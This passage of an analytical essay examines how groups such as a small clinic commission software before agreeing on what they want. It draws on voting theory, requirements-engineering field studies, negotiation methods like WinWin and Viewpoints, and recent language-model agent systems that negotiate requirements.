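Lupia and McCubbins reply that the mathematics proves less than Shepsle claims. He relied partly on Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which concerns rules for combining individuals' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow listed a few reasonable conditions and proved that no rule can meet them all for every possible combination of rankings. He didn't show that failures are common, or that every disagreement causes one.

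Political scientists disagree about how common cycles are. Gerry Mackie, whom Tan quotes, argues that the predictions of chaos fail in experiments and "utterly lack realism." Grofman also expects stable majority outcomes in real conditions. Ingham (2013) thinks Mackie greatly overstates his case, and finds no solid evidence that deliberation has the effect on cycles that some theorists claim. So a developer can't assume that discussion will remove a cycle, but has no reason to suspect one behind every disagreement.

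The legal philosopher Richard Ekins rejects the idea of adding up legislators' intentions. According to Law & Liberty's *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?*, he thinks that sceptics of legislative intent refute only a caricature of it. Legislators propose what the law should be and vote by an established procedure, and afterwards even the losing side thinks that the legislature has made a law. On this view, members can share an intention to make law by this procedure while disagreeing about whether a given text is any good. They can also adopt a meaning without each having thought it through. Collins and Tan, in *Legislative Intent and Agency*, explain that Ekins equates the content of legislative intent with an "open proposal", the meaning that a reasonable lawmaker acting alone and attending to the context would probably intend.

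Collins and Tan doubt that this works. Some legislators may not intend to make law for the common good, as Ekins supposes they all do, and some may never have thought about it. The imaginary lawmaker also seems to have little to do with the legislature itself. Collins and Tan prefer to treat the legislature as an agent whose intentions depend on how a statute fits with its other commitments over time. Tan instead defends adding up intentions, and argues that members who haven't studied a bill can still have intentions about it by relying on their party's experts. Flanagan, in *Collective Mental Action*, starts from Bratman's suggestion that legislators share preferences about procedure, but objects that it would give each legislator a veto.

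I think Ekins's reply is strong on one point. If the receptionist and the doctor accepted the vote and its order as the way to decide, the clinic has chosen A, even though another order would have produced a different result. The developer can build A in good conscience. But the decision covers only what was in the proposal, so the developer still doesn't know what to do about late cancellations, which nobody at the clinic has considered. A Jotwell review of Collins and Tan calls this kind of gap a "no mind" problem.

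### Requests that nobody votes on

Most requests from a team or a household never come to a vote, which removes the one check on the setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model. When the clinic already released 10 slots, the manager had to stop at 14 because the doctor could refuse anything higher. If the manager writes directly to the developer and the doctor never sees the request, the manager can ask for 20 however many slots the clinic releases now.

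The fallback can also change. In the model, the setter can't control it, but once the developer has built a page that releases 20 slots, the clinic will keep that page until somebody changes it. The doctor and the receptionist would both prefer 12, but getting it now takes a new request and perhaps another invoice. The manager can change the fallback even earlier by emailing "I'll go ahead on Friday unless anyone objects", because a colleague who then does nothing has in effect accepted the proposal.

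Voting theorists also assume that the members know what they want. Suppose the doctor has never thought about online slots and settles on a number only after talking to the manager. With no slots released now, the manager can get all 20 if the doctor's ideal is 12, but only 16 if it is 8. Whoever helps the doctor form that first view may therefore have more influence than whoever arranges the vote, and the models don't cover this.

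In other respects the models exaggerate the manager's power. Nobody at a small clinic has a real monopoly on proposals, since the doctor can ask "why not twelve?" over coffee if they know the question is open. The manager also has to work with the other two afterwards. Requesters often aren't scheming, either. The manager who first asked for a booking page had little idea what the others wanted and could not have planned a series of votes around it. But when the group's preferences form a cycle, even an order chosen by accident determines the winner, so the manager's good faith doesn't make the result more representative.

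The person who does the work may also set the agenda. A developer who sends the clinic mock-ups of A and B has left out C, and will probably hear that a majority prefers A. If the developer can reach all three members, it is safer to ask each of them to rank every version and the option of changing nothing. The rankings would reveal the cycle, which a yes-or-no question about one mock-up would hide. They wouldn't settle which version to build, because for each of the three, a majority prefers another. The clinic would then have to find a fourth version or let someone choose.

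## Field studies and interviews: conflicting requirements in organizations

Voting theorists can work out how a manager could influence a vote by setting the agenda, but few organizations vote on what to ask a developer for. Researchers have studied what organizations do instead mostly by interviewing the people who receive the requests, usually in software firms.

### Disagreements that surface once work has begun

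Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe (1988), in *A Field Study of the Software Design Process for Large Systems*, interviewed staff from 17 large projects. They analysed three problems that affected productivity and quality: thinly spread knowledge of the field the software was for, communication breakdowns, and fluctuating and conflicting requirements. According to Johnson's wiki page about the study, *Field Study Of The Software Design Process For Large Systems*, most of the systems were military and usually took hundreds of people five years or more.

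These problems probably make one another worse. Johnson quotes Curtis and colleagues, who report that designers needed scenarios of how people would operate the system, but that customers too seldom passed them on. Without a scenario, a designer who doesn't know the field has little chance of noticing that two requirements can't both be met. In *Not All Conflicts Are the Same* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Berntsson Svensson, 2024), a product owner at a telecommunications company similarly says that very general requirements show no conflict until someone looks at what they mean. The clinic's "booking page" is a requirement of this kind.

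A requirement can also seem to change because a different person is explaining it. In a master's thesis, *Characteristics and Impact of Interpersonal Conflicts on Requirements Risks*, Walia (2012) studied a project to build software for a packaging and printing company. The company's staff were busy, so the analysts could not always see the same person twice. In Walia's illustration, one employee explains a requirement, and when the analysts return a few days later with a doubt about it, a different employee explains it differently. To a developer, the customer seems unable to decide, even if neither employee has changed their mind.

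Interviews depend on what people remember and choose to mention, so recordings of actual meetings are valuable. Walia summarizes a study by Elam and Walz (1988), who videotaped 43 two-hour meetings on one software project over five months, while the customers and the design team were defining the requirements. Conflict made up a consistent but fairly small share of the meetings. The groups did not resolve issues from the top down, and the same issues tended to come back at later meetings. A developer who hears everyone agree at one meeting may therefore see the issue reopened at another. Many conflicts also stay hidden, so the small share does not show that disagreement was rare.

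### Causes of conflict and the usual remedies

Welzel and colleagues held ten interviews, each 45 to 60 minutes long, with eleven people at eight companies. The companies worked in six domains, including cars, medical products, freight and finance, and the participants had five to twenty years' experience with requirements. Participants described conflicts they had encountered, their causes and how people had resolved them. The interviewer then showed them examples from a prepared list to prompt further cases. The researchers coded the answers for recurring themes.

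Welzel and colleagues identified ten types of conflict, including those between teams, with customers and over cost. How people handled a conflict depended a good deal on its cause but little on its type. The researchers sort causes along two dimensions. The first is whether a cause is technical, meaning it lies in the software or its requirements, or social, meaning it lies outside them. The second is how it affects the scope of the work. A cause can constrain the scope, which leaves too few solutions, or leave it undefined, so that people make assumptions that later clash.

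| | Scope too constrained | Scope too undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | *Causes:* inflexible software, fixed qualities such as safety. *Remedies:* rank the requirements, relax or adjust some, design flexible software | *Causes:* vague requirements, or requirements at different levels of detail. *Remedies:* refine them, test a prototype, find out what people really need |
| Social | *Causes:* limited money or time, clashing laws or standards. *Remedies:* rank the requirements, relax some | *Causes:* different viewpoints, misunderstandings, poor coordination. *Remedies:* discussion, joint workshops, a better team structure |

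Conflicts between stakeholders mostly had causes in the right-hand column, which fits the idea that many of them begin with a request whose content nobody has settled. In the bottom right cell, Welzel and colleagues group misunderstandings with real differences in goals, and communication is the main remedy for both. The clinic has to keep the two apart, because talking can remove a misunderstanding but won't by itself settle the clinic's conflict over confirmation.

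A design change can resolve a conflict when the conflicting requests are means to something else. In an example from one interview, one customer wants a red button and another wants a green one, but both may simply need to see more easily what the button does. The developer can add an icon or let each customer choose the colour. A design change would not help the clinic's doctor, who wants the protected hours themselves, or resolve a clash between two laws. An engineer in the car industry described a conflict between European data protection rules and the tachograph, a device that limits how long a driver may drive and has to collect personal data to do so. Companies often resolve conflicts by putting legal requirements first, but that didn't help here because both requirements were legal.

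The table lists the remedies that participants mentioned most often, but Welzel and colleagues did not test whether they work. They chose six of the eleven participants because they were easy to reach, and three of the eleven worked for the same company. The interviewer also picked examples according to each person's role and earlier answers, so the participants did not all respond to the same cases. Every participant considered communication important, but one would expect people to tell a researcher this even if they had recently overruled a colleague.

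### A dispute about who could speak for the client

Walia's thesis is about an abandoned project to automate a printing company's design, costing and sales. A firm in India with 26 employees began the work in February 2009, on a budget equivalent to about US$400,000, and gave up at the end of November, four months after the deadline. The project manager blamed the failure on too many unresolved conflicts. Walia recorded 40 hours of interviews with the project manager and the four analysts who had gathered the requirements, and compared their accounts with the change history of the 289 written requirements. The five then answered questions about each conflict on their own, and discussed the answers they disagreed on.

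They described 13 conflicts. Six concerned administrative procedures, two costs, two priorities, two technical matters and one schedules. Six of the 13 arose at least partly while the analysts were eliciting requirements. Walia gives the administrative share as 47% and the elicitation share as 46%, but both are six out of 13. All 13 conflicts came from a single project that failed, and one more incident would have changed either figure by three or four points.

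Two of the six conflicts under "administrative procedures" were about who could say what the company wanted. The company had not agreed on what the software should do. The analysts asked to meet the chairman, the manager and the head of the relevant department together, to hear every perspective and leave with requirements that all three accepted. The chairman refused. He wanted only himself, or at most the manager, to take part, so that his technical staff could get on with their work. The manager disagreed with him, because only the department heads knew the finer details of what their departments did.

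The project needed both decisions and an account of how the binding or stitching department worked that was detailed enough to automate it. The chairman could supply the decisions, since a chairman normally has the authority to decide who attends a meeting and perhaps what the company buys. But he could not describe the work to the analysts in enough detail.

Nine of the 13 conflicts were between the client and the analysts, and eight of these were still unresolved when the project ended. Only two were within the client's organization. One was the dispute over who should attend, which nobody resolved. In the other, the manager favoured requirements that would cut costs while the department heads favoured ones that would make their work easier, and they usually agreed after a brief discussion. There were probably more than two internal conflicts, because all five of Walia's witnesses worked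 for the developer and the chairman had limited their contact with the people most likely to disagree with him.

Walia also reports that 80% of conflicts contributed to continually changing requirements. The figure refers to four of the five *types* of conflict, and a type counts even if only one incident of that type had the effect. We therefore can't use it to work out how many of the 13 conflicts led to changes. It is also unclear whether the conflicts caused the project to fail. The client's business was expanding, and the chairman expected the developers to meet new requirements within the original budget. That could have ruined the project even if everyone at the printing company had wanted the same software.

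### Who settles a conflict

At the printing company, the core features came from senior people, who also had to approve anything junior staff asked for before the developers could build it. The analysts could negotiate only with the chairman and the manager. Walia asked the five participants to classify how the parties had handled each of the 13 conflicts, using a standard list of styles. They classified five as forcing, which means that one side pushes its view through at the other's expense. Four were smoothing over, two were avoiding, one was compromise and one was problem solving. None was collaboration, which means combining several viewpoints in one solution.

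In the only case of problem solving, the analysts worked in another city and asked for an office at the client's site, but the chairman said there was no room. Two months later, after the client's staff had seen prototypes that lacked functions they expected, the company found an office.

Hadar, Zamansky and Berry, in *The Inconsistency between Theory and Practice in Managing Inconsistency in Requirements Engineering*, studied how practitioners deal with contradictions in written requirements. They interviewed 24 people and gave 27 others an open-ended questionnaire; all 51 had professional experience with requirements. Participants traced some contradictions to sources that disagreed, and others to changes over time or mistaken beliefs about the world. Two of the people who wanted every contradiction removed would ask whoever wrote the requirements which version to build.

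If the contradiction comes from two people who disagree, that advice lets whichever of them did the writing decide. At the clinic, the manager could quickly remove the contradiction between instant confirmation and approval by deleting the receptionist's line. When asked about a contradiction that would be expensive to fix and affect only rare cases, another participant in the study called it a matter for higher management. Those managers may have the authority to decide but may never have used the software.

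Builders make some of the decisions themselves. In a passage quoted by Johnson, Curtis and colleagues report that on about a third of the projects they studied, one senior engineer had remarkable control over the project's direction and outcome, and some people described this engineer as having "saved" the system. These engineers stood out because they knew the field far better than their colleagues. The passage doesn't describe them arbitrating between stakeholders, but anyone with that much control over a design will decide many questions that the customer has left open.

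Welzel and colleagues' participants described a more cooperative process, in which they rank requirements by bringing the right stakeholders together. Two of them were product owners, whose job often includes setting priorities. These firms may handle conflicts better than the printing company did. The accounts may also differ because Welzel and colleagues asked people how they resolve conflicts, while participants in the printing company study went through 13 conflicts on a project that collapsed.

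### What the losing side hears

Neither Welzel and colleagues nor Walia reports whether anyone tells stakeholders when a conflicting requirement is chosen over theirs. Their accounts contain only indirect clues. At the printing company, the developers released a new prototype every two weeks and collected junior employees' requirements after showing them each one. A department head could notice that a request was missing from the next version, but would not know whether the chairman had rejected it or the developers had not reached it yet.

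Several participants in Welzel and colleagues' study said that people need to see the value of a solution before a misalignment can end, which at least implies telling them what the solution is. Welzel and colleagues also recommend documenting the reasons behind requirements and design choices. In Hadar and colleagues' study, many of the practitioners who came to accept leaving a contradiction in place also stressed writing it down. Such a record helps the next developer, but someone like the clinic's receptionist is unlikely to read it.

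### What the samples leave out

The interview studies and Walia's study show that practitioners in several industries know the problem well, but not how often groups commission work before they have agreed on it. To measure that, a researcher would have to collect a representative set of requests and question each member of the commissioning group separately before the work began. The interview studies started from people who already dealt with conflicting requirements, and Walia's started from a project that had failed. They also count only conflicts that somebody noticed. An analyst won't remember a conflict if the developer builds the manager's page and the doctor quietly works around it.

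Nearly all the participants build or manage software, so few of them are people on whose behalf a request was made. Abdeen, Wnuk and colleagues (2025) studied other industries, with one case study of road building and one of railways. They interviewed ten experts at three companies and identified 13 challenges in how clients and suppliers communicate about requirements. Difficulties with requests therefore also occur outside software. However, this study is about communication between organizations, and a client can communicate badly with its supplier even if its own members agree.

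### Why organizations leave goals unsettled

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March give a reason to doubt that organizations should settle their goals before they ask for anything. They describe a firm as a coalition of people who want different things, including managers, workers, shareholders and customers. The goals these people agree on tend to be very vague. The firm keeps going because it contains its conflicts without fully resolving them, which Cyert and March call *quasi-resolution of conflict*. It does this in three ways.

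Under *local rationality*, each department deals with its own part of a problem and pursues its own goal, so the sales department thinks about sales and the production department about production. The clinic already does something similar. The manager watches how full the calendar is, the doctor decides how to spend the day, and neither has to approve the other's reasoning.

Firms also use *acceptable-level decision rules*, and look for results that are good enough rather than the best possible. Goals that conflict when everyone maximizes can be compatible when everyone accepts less. If the manager is satisfied with filling nine slots in ten instead of all of them, the remaining tenth may cover the hours that the doctor wants to protect.

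A firm that uses *sequential attention to goals* deals with conflicting demands at different times. Under pressure both to please customers and to keep production steady, it does first one and then the other, so it never has to weigh them against each other. The clinic might spend January filling gaps in the calendar, then block out some afternoons in March after the doctor complains about a backlog of test results. The three people get through the year without a fight, though the changes may look inconsistent to an outsider.

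Eric Eisenberg, in "Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication" (1984), describes people who are vague on purpose because it helps them reach their goals. A broad statement of purpose lets members interpret it in their own ways and still feel that they belong to the same enterprise. It also makes change easier, because people can reinterpret the old words instead of giving them up, and it lets a speaker later deny meaning anything specific. When the manager promises "a page that works for everyone", the receptionist may think this includes approval and the doctor may think it includes protected hours, so both go back to work content. The developer can't tell from the promise whether the manager was being tactful or hadn't thought about it.

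Hadar and colleagues recount that in the early 1990s, requirements researchers treated inconsistency as something to eliminate as soon as it was found. From about 2000, some researchers argued that this could do harm, because a team that forces an early decision may commit to a choice that later proves wrong. They recommended tolerating an inconsistency until the team knows enough to resolve it properly. A team can even tolerate one permanently if it affects only rare cases. Designers of traffic lights, for example, assume that all drivers stop at red, although they know that some don't.

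Most practitioners had not adopted this advice. Only 10 of the 24 strategies that participants offered included any toleration, temporary or permanent. When the interviewers asked them to imagine a contradiction that was expensive to fix and affected only rare cases, some accepted at once that they could leave it. Others first rejected the idea outright, then reluctantly accepted it. Hadar and colleagues suggest that a fast, intuitive dislike of contradiction gives way to slower reasoning about costs. That may be part of it, but a simpler explanation is that, as one participant pointed out, whoever implements the system has to know which of the two requirements to follow.

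### How the decision passes to the builder

A clinic can work with a vague goal for years because people interpret it case by case. Software has to apply a definite rule to every booking, including those that patients make at night when nobody is at the desk. This undermines each of the arrangements that Cyert and March describe. The manager and the doctor can no longer keep to their own areas, because one booking page covers both their concerns. An efficient page will also fill the spare slots that made their goals compatible. And the clinic can't attend to filling gaps one month and protecting hours the next, because the rules for both run at the same time.

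The printing company seems to have met this problem. According to Walia, it kept changing its cost formulas as the seasons, material prices and competition changed. It also sometimes outsourced parts of its artwork and sometimes did them itself. The analysts wanted fixed formulas and a standard procedure, but the chairman refused both. The analysts saw this as an obstacle because requirements appeared and disappeared with each change. But the company may have had good reasons to stay flexible, and a standard procedure would have made that harder.

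If the client won't decide, the developer has to, whether by choosing carefully or by keeping the default setting of whatever booking software they started from. Either way, someone who will never work at the clinic has decided for its staff. This is less worrying when the developer knows the field well, but Curtis and colleagues found that such knowledge was scarce. In a comment on Johnson's page, Martine Devos writes that users sometimes don't want to share how they work, for instance when they have informal workarounds alongside the official procedure. She adds that an organization often has more than one "truth", and asks whether "the user" is the manager or the people who deal with customers.

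The arguments for and against leaving goals open mostly concern different situations, so they conflict less than they seem to. Researchers who recommend tolerating inconsistency also tell teams to record each case, so that everyone on the project can see that a question remains open. Leaving a goal open is most dangerous when only the developer knows there was a question. A developer who tells all three members of the clinic "I have assumed instant confirmation, and you haven't decided this yet" has still made a provisional choice, but the receptionist can object.

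Flexible software can help an organization postpone a decision. Five of Welzel and colleagues' participants recommended it, though it can take a lot of resources to build. The clinic's page could include a switch between instant confirmation and approval. But the switch has to start in one position, which becomes the default, and if only the manager has the password to change it, the clinic has mostly made the decision already.

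Welzel now aims to create a framework that lets autonomous systems resolve conflicts between requirements while running and involve humans only when necessary. The system, rather than the developer, would then make the choice, and much would depend on what counts as necessary. A system that consults people only when it can find no workable solution would never consult the clinic about confirmation, because confirming every booking immediately is technically workable.

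## Trials of methods for settling requirements before work starts

At the printing company, junior staff mostly told the analysts what they needed only after seeing a prototype. Since the early 1990s, requirements researchers have designed methods for drawing out such needs, and dealing with conflicts between them, before building starts. They have proposed these methods much more often than they have tested them.

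### Keeping each person's account separate

Anthony Finkelstein, Jeff Kramer, Bashar Nuseibeh and two colleagues proposed the Viewpoints framework in 1992. Analysts who use it keep a separate viewpoint for each party rather than merging everyone's wishes into one specification. Each viewpoint is owned by the party or an analyst acting for them. It contains a description, the part of the world the description covers, its notation, instructions for building and checking it, and a history of changes.

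Rules connect the viewpoints. A rule might require any two descriptions of the same appointment slot to agree on how the slot is booked. If a check finds that they differ, the analysts record an inconsistency, and the owners decide whether to fix it, postpone it or accept it. Steve Easterbrook and Nuseibeh developed this part of the method in the mid-1990s. Shrikhande (2007), in *Model-based Analysis and Visualization of Conflicting Requirements in the Early Stages*, reports Easterbrook's view that conflicts are often suppressed or ignored because people have no way to express them.

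At the clinic, the manager's viewpoint would show a slot changing directly from "free" to "booked" when a patient clicks on it. The receptionist's would include a step in between, "waiting for approval". The rule about slots would then fail, giving the developer a written record of the inconsistency and the two people whose viewpoints conflict. But a check can only find what somebody has written a rule for. If all three descriptions leave out late cancellations, every rule holds even though nobody has settled how to handle them.

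In 1999, Easterbrook and Nuseibeh worked with Tim Menzies and Sam Waugh to test one possible benefit of the method, using computer experiments on models that ranged from correct to badly wrong. Keeping conflicting viewpoints side by side made no significant difference to what the models could express. The researchers noted that viewpoints might still help draw requirements out of people, which the experiments did not test because they involved no stakeholders.

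### Goals that clash only in some circumstances

Two people can also agree to each other's goals in good faith and still run into a conflict later. Axel van Lamsweerde, Robert Darimont and Emmanuel Letier defined this situation in 1998 and called it *divergence*. A set of goals is divergent if there is a *boundary condition* B that meets three tests:

- B, the facts about the domain and all the goals together yield a contradiction.
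- If any one of the goals is dropped, the contradiction disappears.
- B can actually happen.

One of the clinic's goals, *Fill empty slots*, means that whenever a patient asks for an empty slot, the page books it for them. Another, *Keep protected blocks*, means that the page never books a patient into a protected slot. The relevant domain fact is that a slot stays protected when a patient asks for it.

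Let B be "a patient asks for a slot that is both empty and protected". The first goal requires the page to book the patient, but the second forbids it because the slot is still protected, so the goals contradict each other. Without the first goal, the page could refuse the patient, and without the second, it could make the booking, so the contradiction depends on both goals. B is also possible, since a patient could ask for the hour on Tuesday that the doctor keeps for test results.

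If patients ask only for ordinary slots, the page can meet both goals, perhaps for weeks, so the manager and the doctor could both approve a list containing the two goals without noticing a problem. With the boundary condition, the developer can ask what the page should do when someone asks for an empty protected slot, which is a much better question than "do your goals conflict?"

Van Lamsweerde and his colleagues also described ways to remove a divergence, such as preventing the boundary condition or weakening one of the goals. The clinic could prevent B by hiding protected slots from patients. That would satisfy both goals as written, but the hour would stay empty, and the manager wanted a full calendar. The clinic could instead weaken the doctor's goal by releasing any protected slot that is still empty on the morning of the slot. But protected slots never have patients in them, so this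 would release them all.

The clinic can't use the definition to decide which goal should give way. The 1998 paper applies the definition to worked examples. In one, a journal promises its reviewers anonymity but also passes on their reports unaltered, which is a problem if the wording identifies a reviewer. These examples show that the reasoning works on written goals, but not that the people who hold the goals would accept the result.

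### WinWin: negotiating until nobody objects

Barry Boehm's WinWin method, developed at the University of Southern California (USC), requires the parties to reach agreement themselves. It rests on the theory that a project succeeds if and only if it makes winners of all its "success-critical" stakeholders. In *The WinWin Approach*, Boehm and Kitapci describe typical cases in which two parties gain at a third's expense. For example, a developer and a customer may be happy with a quick, cheap product that its users then have to put up with. Eventually the developer loses its reputation and the customer pays to have the work redone.

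The method has four kinds of record:

- A *win condition* is something a stakeholder wants or a limit they need respected.
- An *issue* is a conflict between win conditions, or a risk or uncertainty attached to them.
- An *option* is a possible way to resolve an issue.
- An *agreement* is a win condition or an option that everyone has accepted.

In EasyWinWin, a later version, the group starts from a standard outline of topics and adapts it to the project. Members then brainstorm on electronic pages that the software swaps between them at random, so each person adds to what others have written. A facilitator helps them turn these ideas into a list of win conditions, which they rate for business importance and ease of implementation. Any win condition that everyone accepts becomes an agreement straight away. The group records the rest as issues and looks for options to resolve them.

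The process is finished when the agreements cover every win condition and no issue remains open, which Boehm and Kitapci call *equilibrium*. The stakeholders can also end it by agreeing to abandon the project because they can't resolve an issue. Boehm and Kitapci consider it much better to discover this before developers build the system than after.

Suppose the manager enters "patients get a confirmed time at once" and the receptionist enters "I check each booking first". These win conditions conflict, so they register an issue. Someone proposes instant confirmation for returning patients and approval for new ones, and all three accept. The doctor's win condition about protected hours also becomes an agreement if the manager accepts the empty slots. The clinic has then reached equilibrium, although nobody has mentioned late cancellations. The outline of topics could prevent this omission,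 but only if it includes cancellations.

Because everyone has to agree, the manager can't get open booking by arranging the order of votes. But the fallback, which is to keep taking bookings by phone, still affects the bargaining. The receptionist, who answers the phone, would lose the most if the talks failed and so may accept a rather poor option.

#### Results from student projects

Most of the evidence on WinWin comes from courses at USC, where teams of students planned and sometimes built software for real clients. In *Comparing software system requirements negotiation patterns*, Egyed and Boehm studied 23 three-person teams that negotiated requirements for a hypothetical library system in 1995, and 14 six-person teams that negotiated requirements for real digital library systems in 1996. Repeatability was hard to achieve in 1995 and even harder in 1996. Different groups apparently do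 not reach the same result by following the same procedure, even when their tasks are similar.

According to *Developing Multimedia Applications with the WinWin Spiral Model*, fifteen teams of computer science students used the method to design multimedia archives for the USC library. All of them finished on schedule, and the results satisfied the library's clients with one exception. Boehm (2000), in *WinWin Extensions for the Evolutionary Design of Complex Systems*, gives figures for several years of such projects:

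| USC projects | 1996–97 | 1997–98 | 1998–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams in the planning stage | 15 | 16 | 20 |
| Teams that failed the first review | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Teams that went on to build | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Applications that satisfied their clients | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Applications that came into use | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The following year, none of 21 teams failed the first review. Clients rated the plans between 4.46 and 4.74 out of 5 over the four years. Boehm sees a strong general trend toward passed reviews, satisfied clients and software in use.

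The negotiation may account for only part of the teams' success. The teams also followed about 200 pages of guidelines for the rest of the project, and Boehm's group improved those guidelines from year to year. The table includes no teams that worked without the method. The first review went less well at Columbia University, where 10 of the 20 undergraduate teams using the approach in 1999 failed it, though all 20 passed the second.

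The last two rows of the table show that clients were satisfied with 16 applications, but only seven came into use. A client can therefore approve of a result without using it. This doesn't prove that clients had agreed to the wrong thing, because changed circumstances made some projects irrelevant.

#### What happened to the tool

Boehm reports that stakeholders used the WinWin software successfully in more than 100 negotiations with real clients at the two universities. Several defence organizations and contractors also tried it, but none kept using it. One reason was that its strict rules, such as a ban on creating records out of sequence, made it too awkward for negotiations that needed flexibility. It also ran on Unix servers when most organizations used Windows, it worked poorly with other group software, and no company supported it. Boehm's group and a commercial partner developed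 EasyWinWin in response to these problems.

*Process Implications of Social Networking-Based Requirements Negotiation Tools* reports that non-technical stakeholders still had trouble using a later version based on a wiki. The developers replaced the wiki version with Winbook, modeled on Facebook and Gmail, and tried it on 14 small projects. A clinic could reach equilibrium simply because its receptionist found the tool confusing and stopped entering win conditions.

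Shrikhande tested WinWin on the case of a client and a developer who had finished negotiating a few months earlier without using a formal model. He applied WinWin and two other models to the record of these talks to see whether each could characterize the conflicts, display them and generate workable solutions. He found each model useful in some way, so he combined all three into a hybrid. But because the two sides had already settled, the study couldn't show whether they would have accepted any of the models' solutions.

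### Naming one person to decide

A group can skip the negotiation by giving one person the final decision. The *Scrum Guide*, the official description of a popular way of organizing software teams, gives it to the *product owner*, who manages and orders the list of what the team might build. Under the guide, the product owner must be one person, not a committee. The product owner may represent many stakeholders, but anyone who wants to change the list has to persuade the product owner, and the whole organization has to respect that person's decisions.

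If the clinic makes its manager the product owner, the receptionist can still argue for approval and the doctor for protected hours, but neither has the veto they would have under WinWin. The manager considers their wishes and decides. The developer gets a clear answer and knows whom to ask about late cancellations, which neither Viewpoints nor WinWin can guarantee.

The manager's choices then count as the clinic's only if the manager has the authority to make them and stays within its limits. Adopting the title in an email to the developer does not give the manager that authority.

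The *Scrum Guide* is a rulebook and reports no trials. Its approach of having one product owner decide is quicker than negotiation, which is often reason enough to use it. But it relies heavily on the product owner's knowledge, and the printing company's chairman would have known too little about his departments' work to fill the role well. An experiment could give similar groups the same task, let half negotiate and half name a decider, and compare the results and what the members thought of them afterwards.

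### Language-model agents that negotiate requirements

In 2026, a group based at Waseda University in Tokyo published two systems in which language models do the negotiating. *QUARE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from a short project description, between 58 and 323 words long in their tests. Five agents read it and write requirements, each representing one concern: safety, efficiency, sustainability, trustworthiness (security and privacy) or responsibility (ethics and compliance). A sixth agent coordinates them.

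None of these agents represents a person. They all run on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and differ only in their instructions. Cheng and colleagues compare them to review roles in an organization, such as a safety officer or a security analyst. At the clinic, the efficiency agent would probably sound a bit like the manager, but no agent would represent the receptionist.

To find conflicts, QUARE measures how similar the requirements are in meaning and picks out pairs that score above 0.85. The model then labels each pair as redundant, as competing for a limited resource, or as logically incompatible. For conflicting pairs, one agent makes a proposal, others criticize it, and the system combines the proposal with the criticisms, for at most three rounds. In an example about a self-driving car, the safety agent allows 500 milliseconds for combining data from the car's sensors,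 to leave time for fault checks, while the efficiency agent allows only 30 milliseconds. The result is a fast path that takes up to 30 milliseconds in at least 99% of cases, plus a slower check that runs in the background when something looks wrong.

This improves on splitting the difference, and a human team might well have been pleased with it. But the first step could miss conflicts like the clinic's. "Fill empty slots" and "keep protected blocks" share few words, and if their similarity score is too low, the pair never reaches the model. The researchers chose the threshold using only the self-driving car example, where thresholds above 0.90 missed genuine conflicts.

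Cheng and colleagues tested QUARE on five projects, including a cash machine and a library system. They compared it with their own reconstructions of two earlier multi-agent systems, MARE and iReDev, because neither system's code had been published.

| Average over five projects | MARE | iReDev | QUARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements written | 24.4 | 28.1 | 35.0 |
| Detected conflicts resolved | 66.7% | 46.7% | 25.0% |
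| Similarity to the agents' first drafts | 89.0% | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| Clauses of industry standards covered | 47.6% | 47.8% | 98.2% |
| Feasibility, judged by a model (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.75 | 4.96 |
| Feasibility, judged by people (1–5) | 4.27 | 4.27 | 4.30 |

QUARE resolves the lowest share of conflicts, which its developers attribute to its finding 3.2 times as many as MARE. The figures partly support this explanation, since QUARE resolves slightly more conflicts in total. For every 100 conflicts that MARE finds, it resolves about 67, while QUARE finds 320 and resolves 80. But QUARE leaves about 240 open, compared with MARE's 33. A later stage deals with these by applying priority weights, which are equal unless someone changes them. People can review a record of the conflicts, but only after the system has produced a finished set of requirements.

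The similarity figures compare the final requirements with what the agents wrote at the start, not with what anyone wanted. QUARE also scores 100% for preserving meaning during the negotiation, but this is almost guaranteed because that stage attaches notes to the requirements without changing their text. Its coverage of standards comes mainly from a separate step that checks requirements against the relevant clauses, which the other two systems lack. Its large advantage in feasibility almost disappears when two people score a sample of 74 requirements.

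iReDev was designed to consult people during the process, but Cheng and colleagues replaced them with more language-model agents to automate the comparison. They acknowledge that the agents' feedback may not match the quality of human feedback.

#### Recording why a requirement won

*ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same five kinds of agent but changes how the system decides what to accept. It uses Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory of argumentation, in which arguments can attack one another. An argument is acceptable if nothing attacks it, or if accepted arguments attack all its attackers.

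Suppose ArgRE had agents for the clinic's staff. The manager's agent proposes confirming every booking instantly. The receptionist's agent attacks this proposal with the objection that new patients often choose the wrong type of appointment. The manager's agent then suggests instant confirmation for returning patients only. This refinement attacks both the original proposal, which it replaces, and the objection, which it answers. Nothing attacks the refinement, so the system accepts it and drops the other two. The clinic can later look up why new patients have to wait for confirmation.

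An argument also succeeds if nobody is there to attack it, so "open every hour to returning patients" goes through if no agent represents the doctor. A program decides that the refinement has answered the objection, though only the receptionist could confirm this.

The formal rules can produce odd results even with all the agents present. When applied to the self-driving car, they put both the original 500-millisecond limit and the design that replaced it in the accepted set, because accepted arguments defeat every argument that attacked the old limit. A later step merges the two and keeps the old limit only as part of the history. The paper's diagram, however, leaves the old limit out of the accepted set.

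In the main result, three independent raters scored how well the material justified each accepted requirement, and ArgRE averaged 4.32 out of 5, against 3.07 for a version without formal argumentation. The comparison favored ArgRE because the raters saw its argument graph and a summary of its history, but only a bare list of requirements for the other version. It also covered only 21 requirements from three projects, and the raters agreed with one another only weakly (0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

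ArgRE could reconstruct the complete history of about 41% of its accepted requirements, ranging from 19% for the self-driving car to 72% for a bookkeeping system. Coverage of standards fell from 98.2% to 84.7%, mostly because the argumentation rules exclude drafts that a later refinement replaced.

In the standard procedure, agents negotiate in pairs, so conflicts across pairs can go unnoticed. When the researchers added a round to address these conflicts, the choice of acceptance rule began to affect the result. For the self-driving car, the fast path clashed with the sustainability agent's limit on power. A cautious rule rejected both requirements and flagged the gap for a person to review. A more permissive rule, which ranked safety above efficiency and efficiency above sustainability, kept the fast path. Whoever sets that ranking has much the same power as a product owner, even if they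 were not given that role.

### An agreement that no stakeholder made

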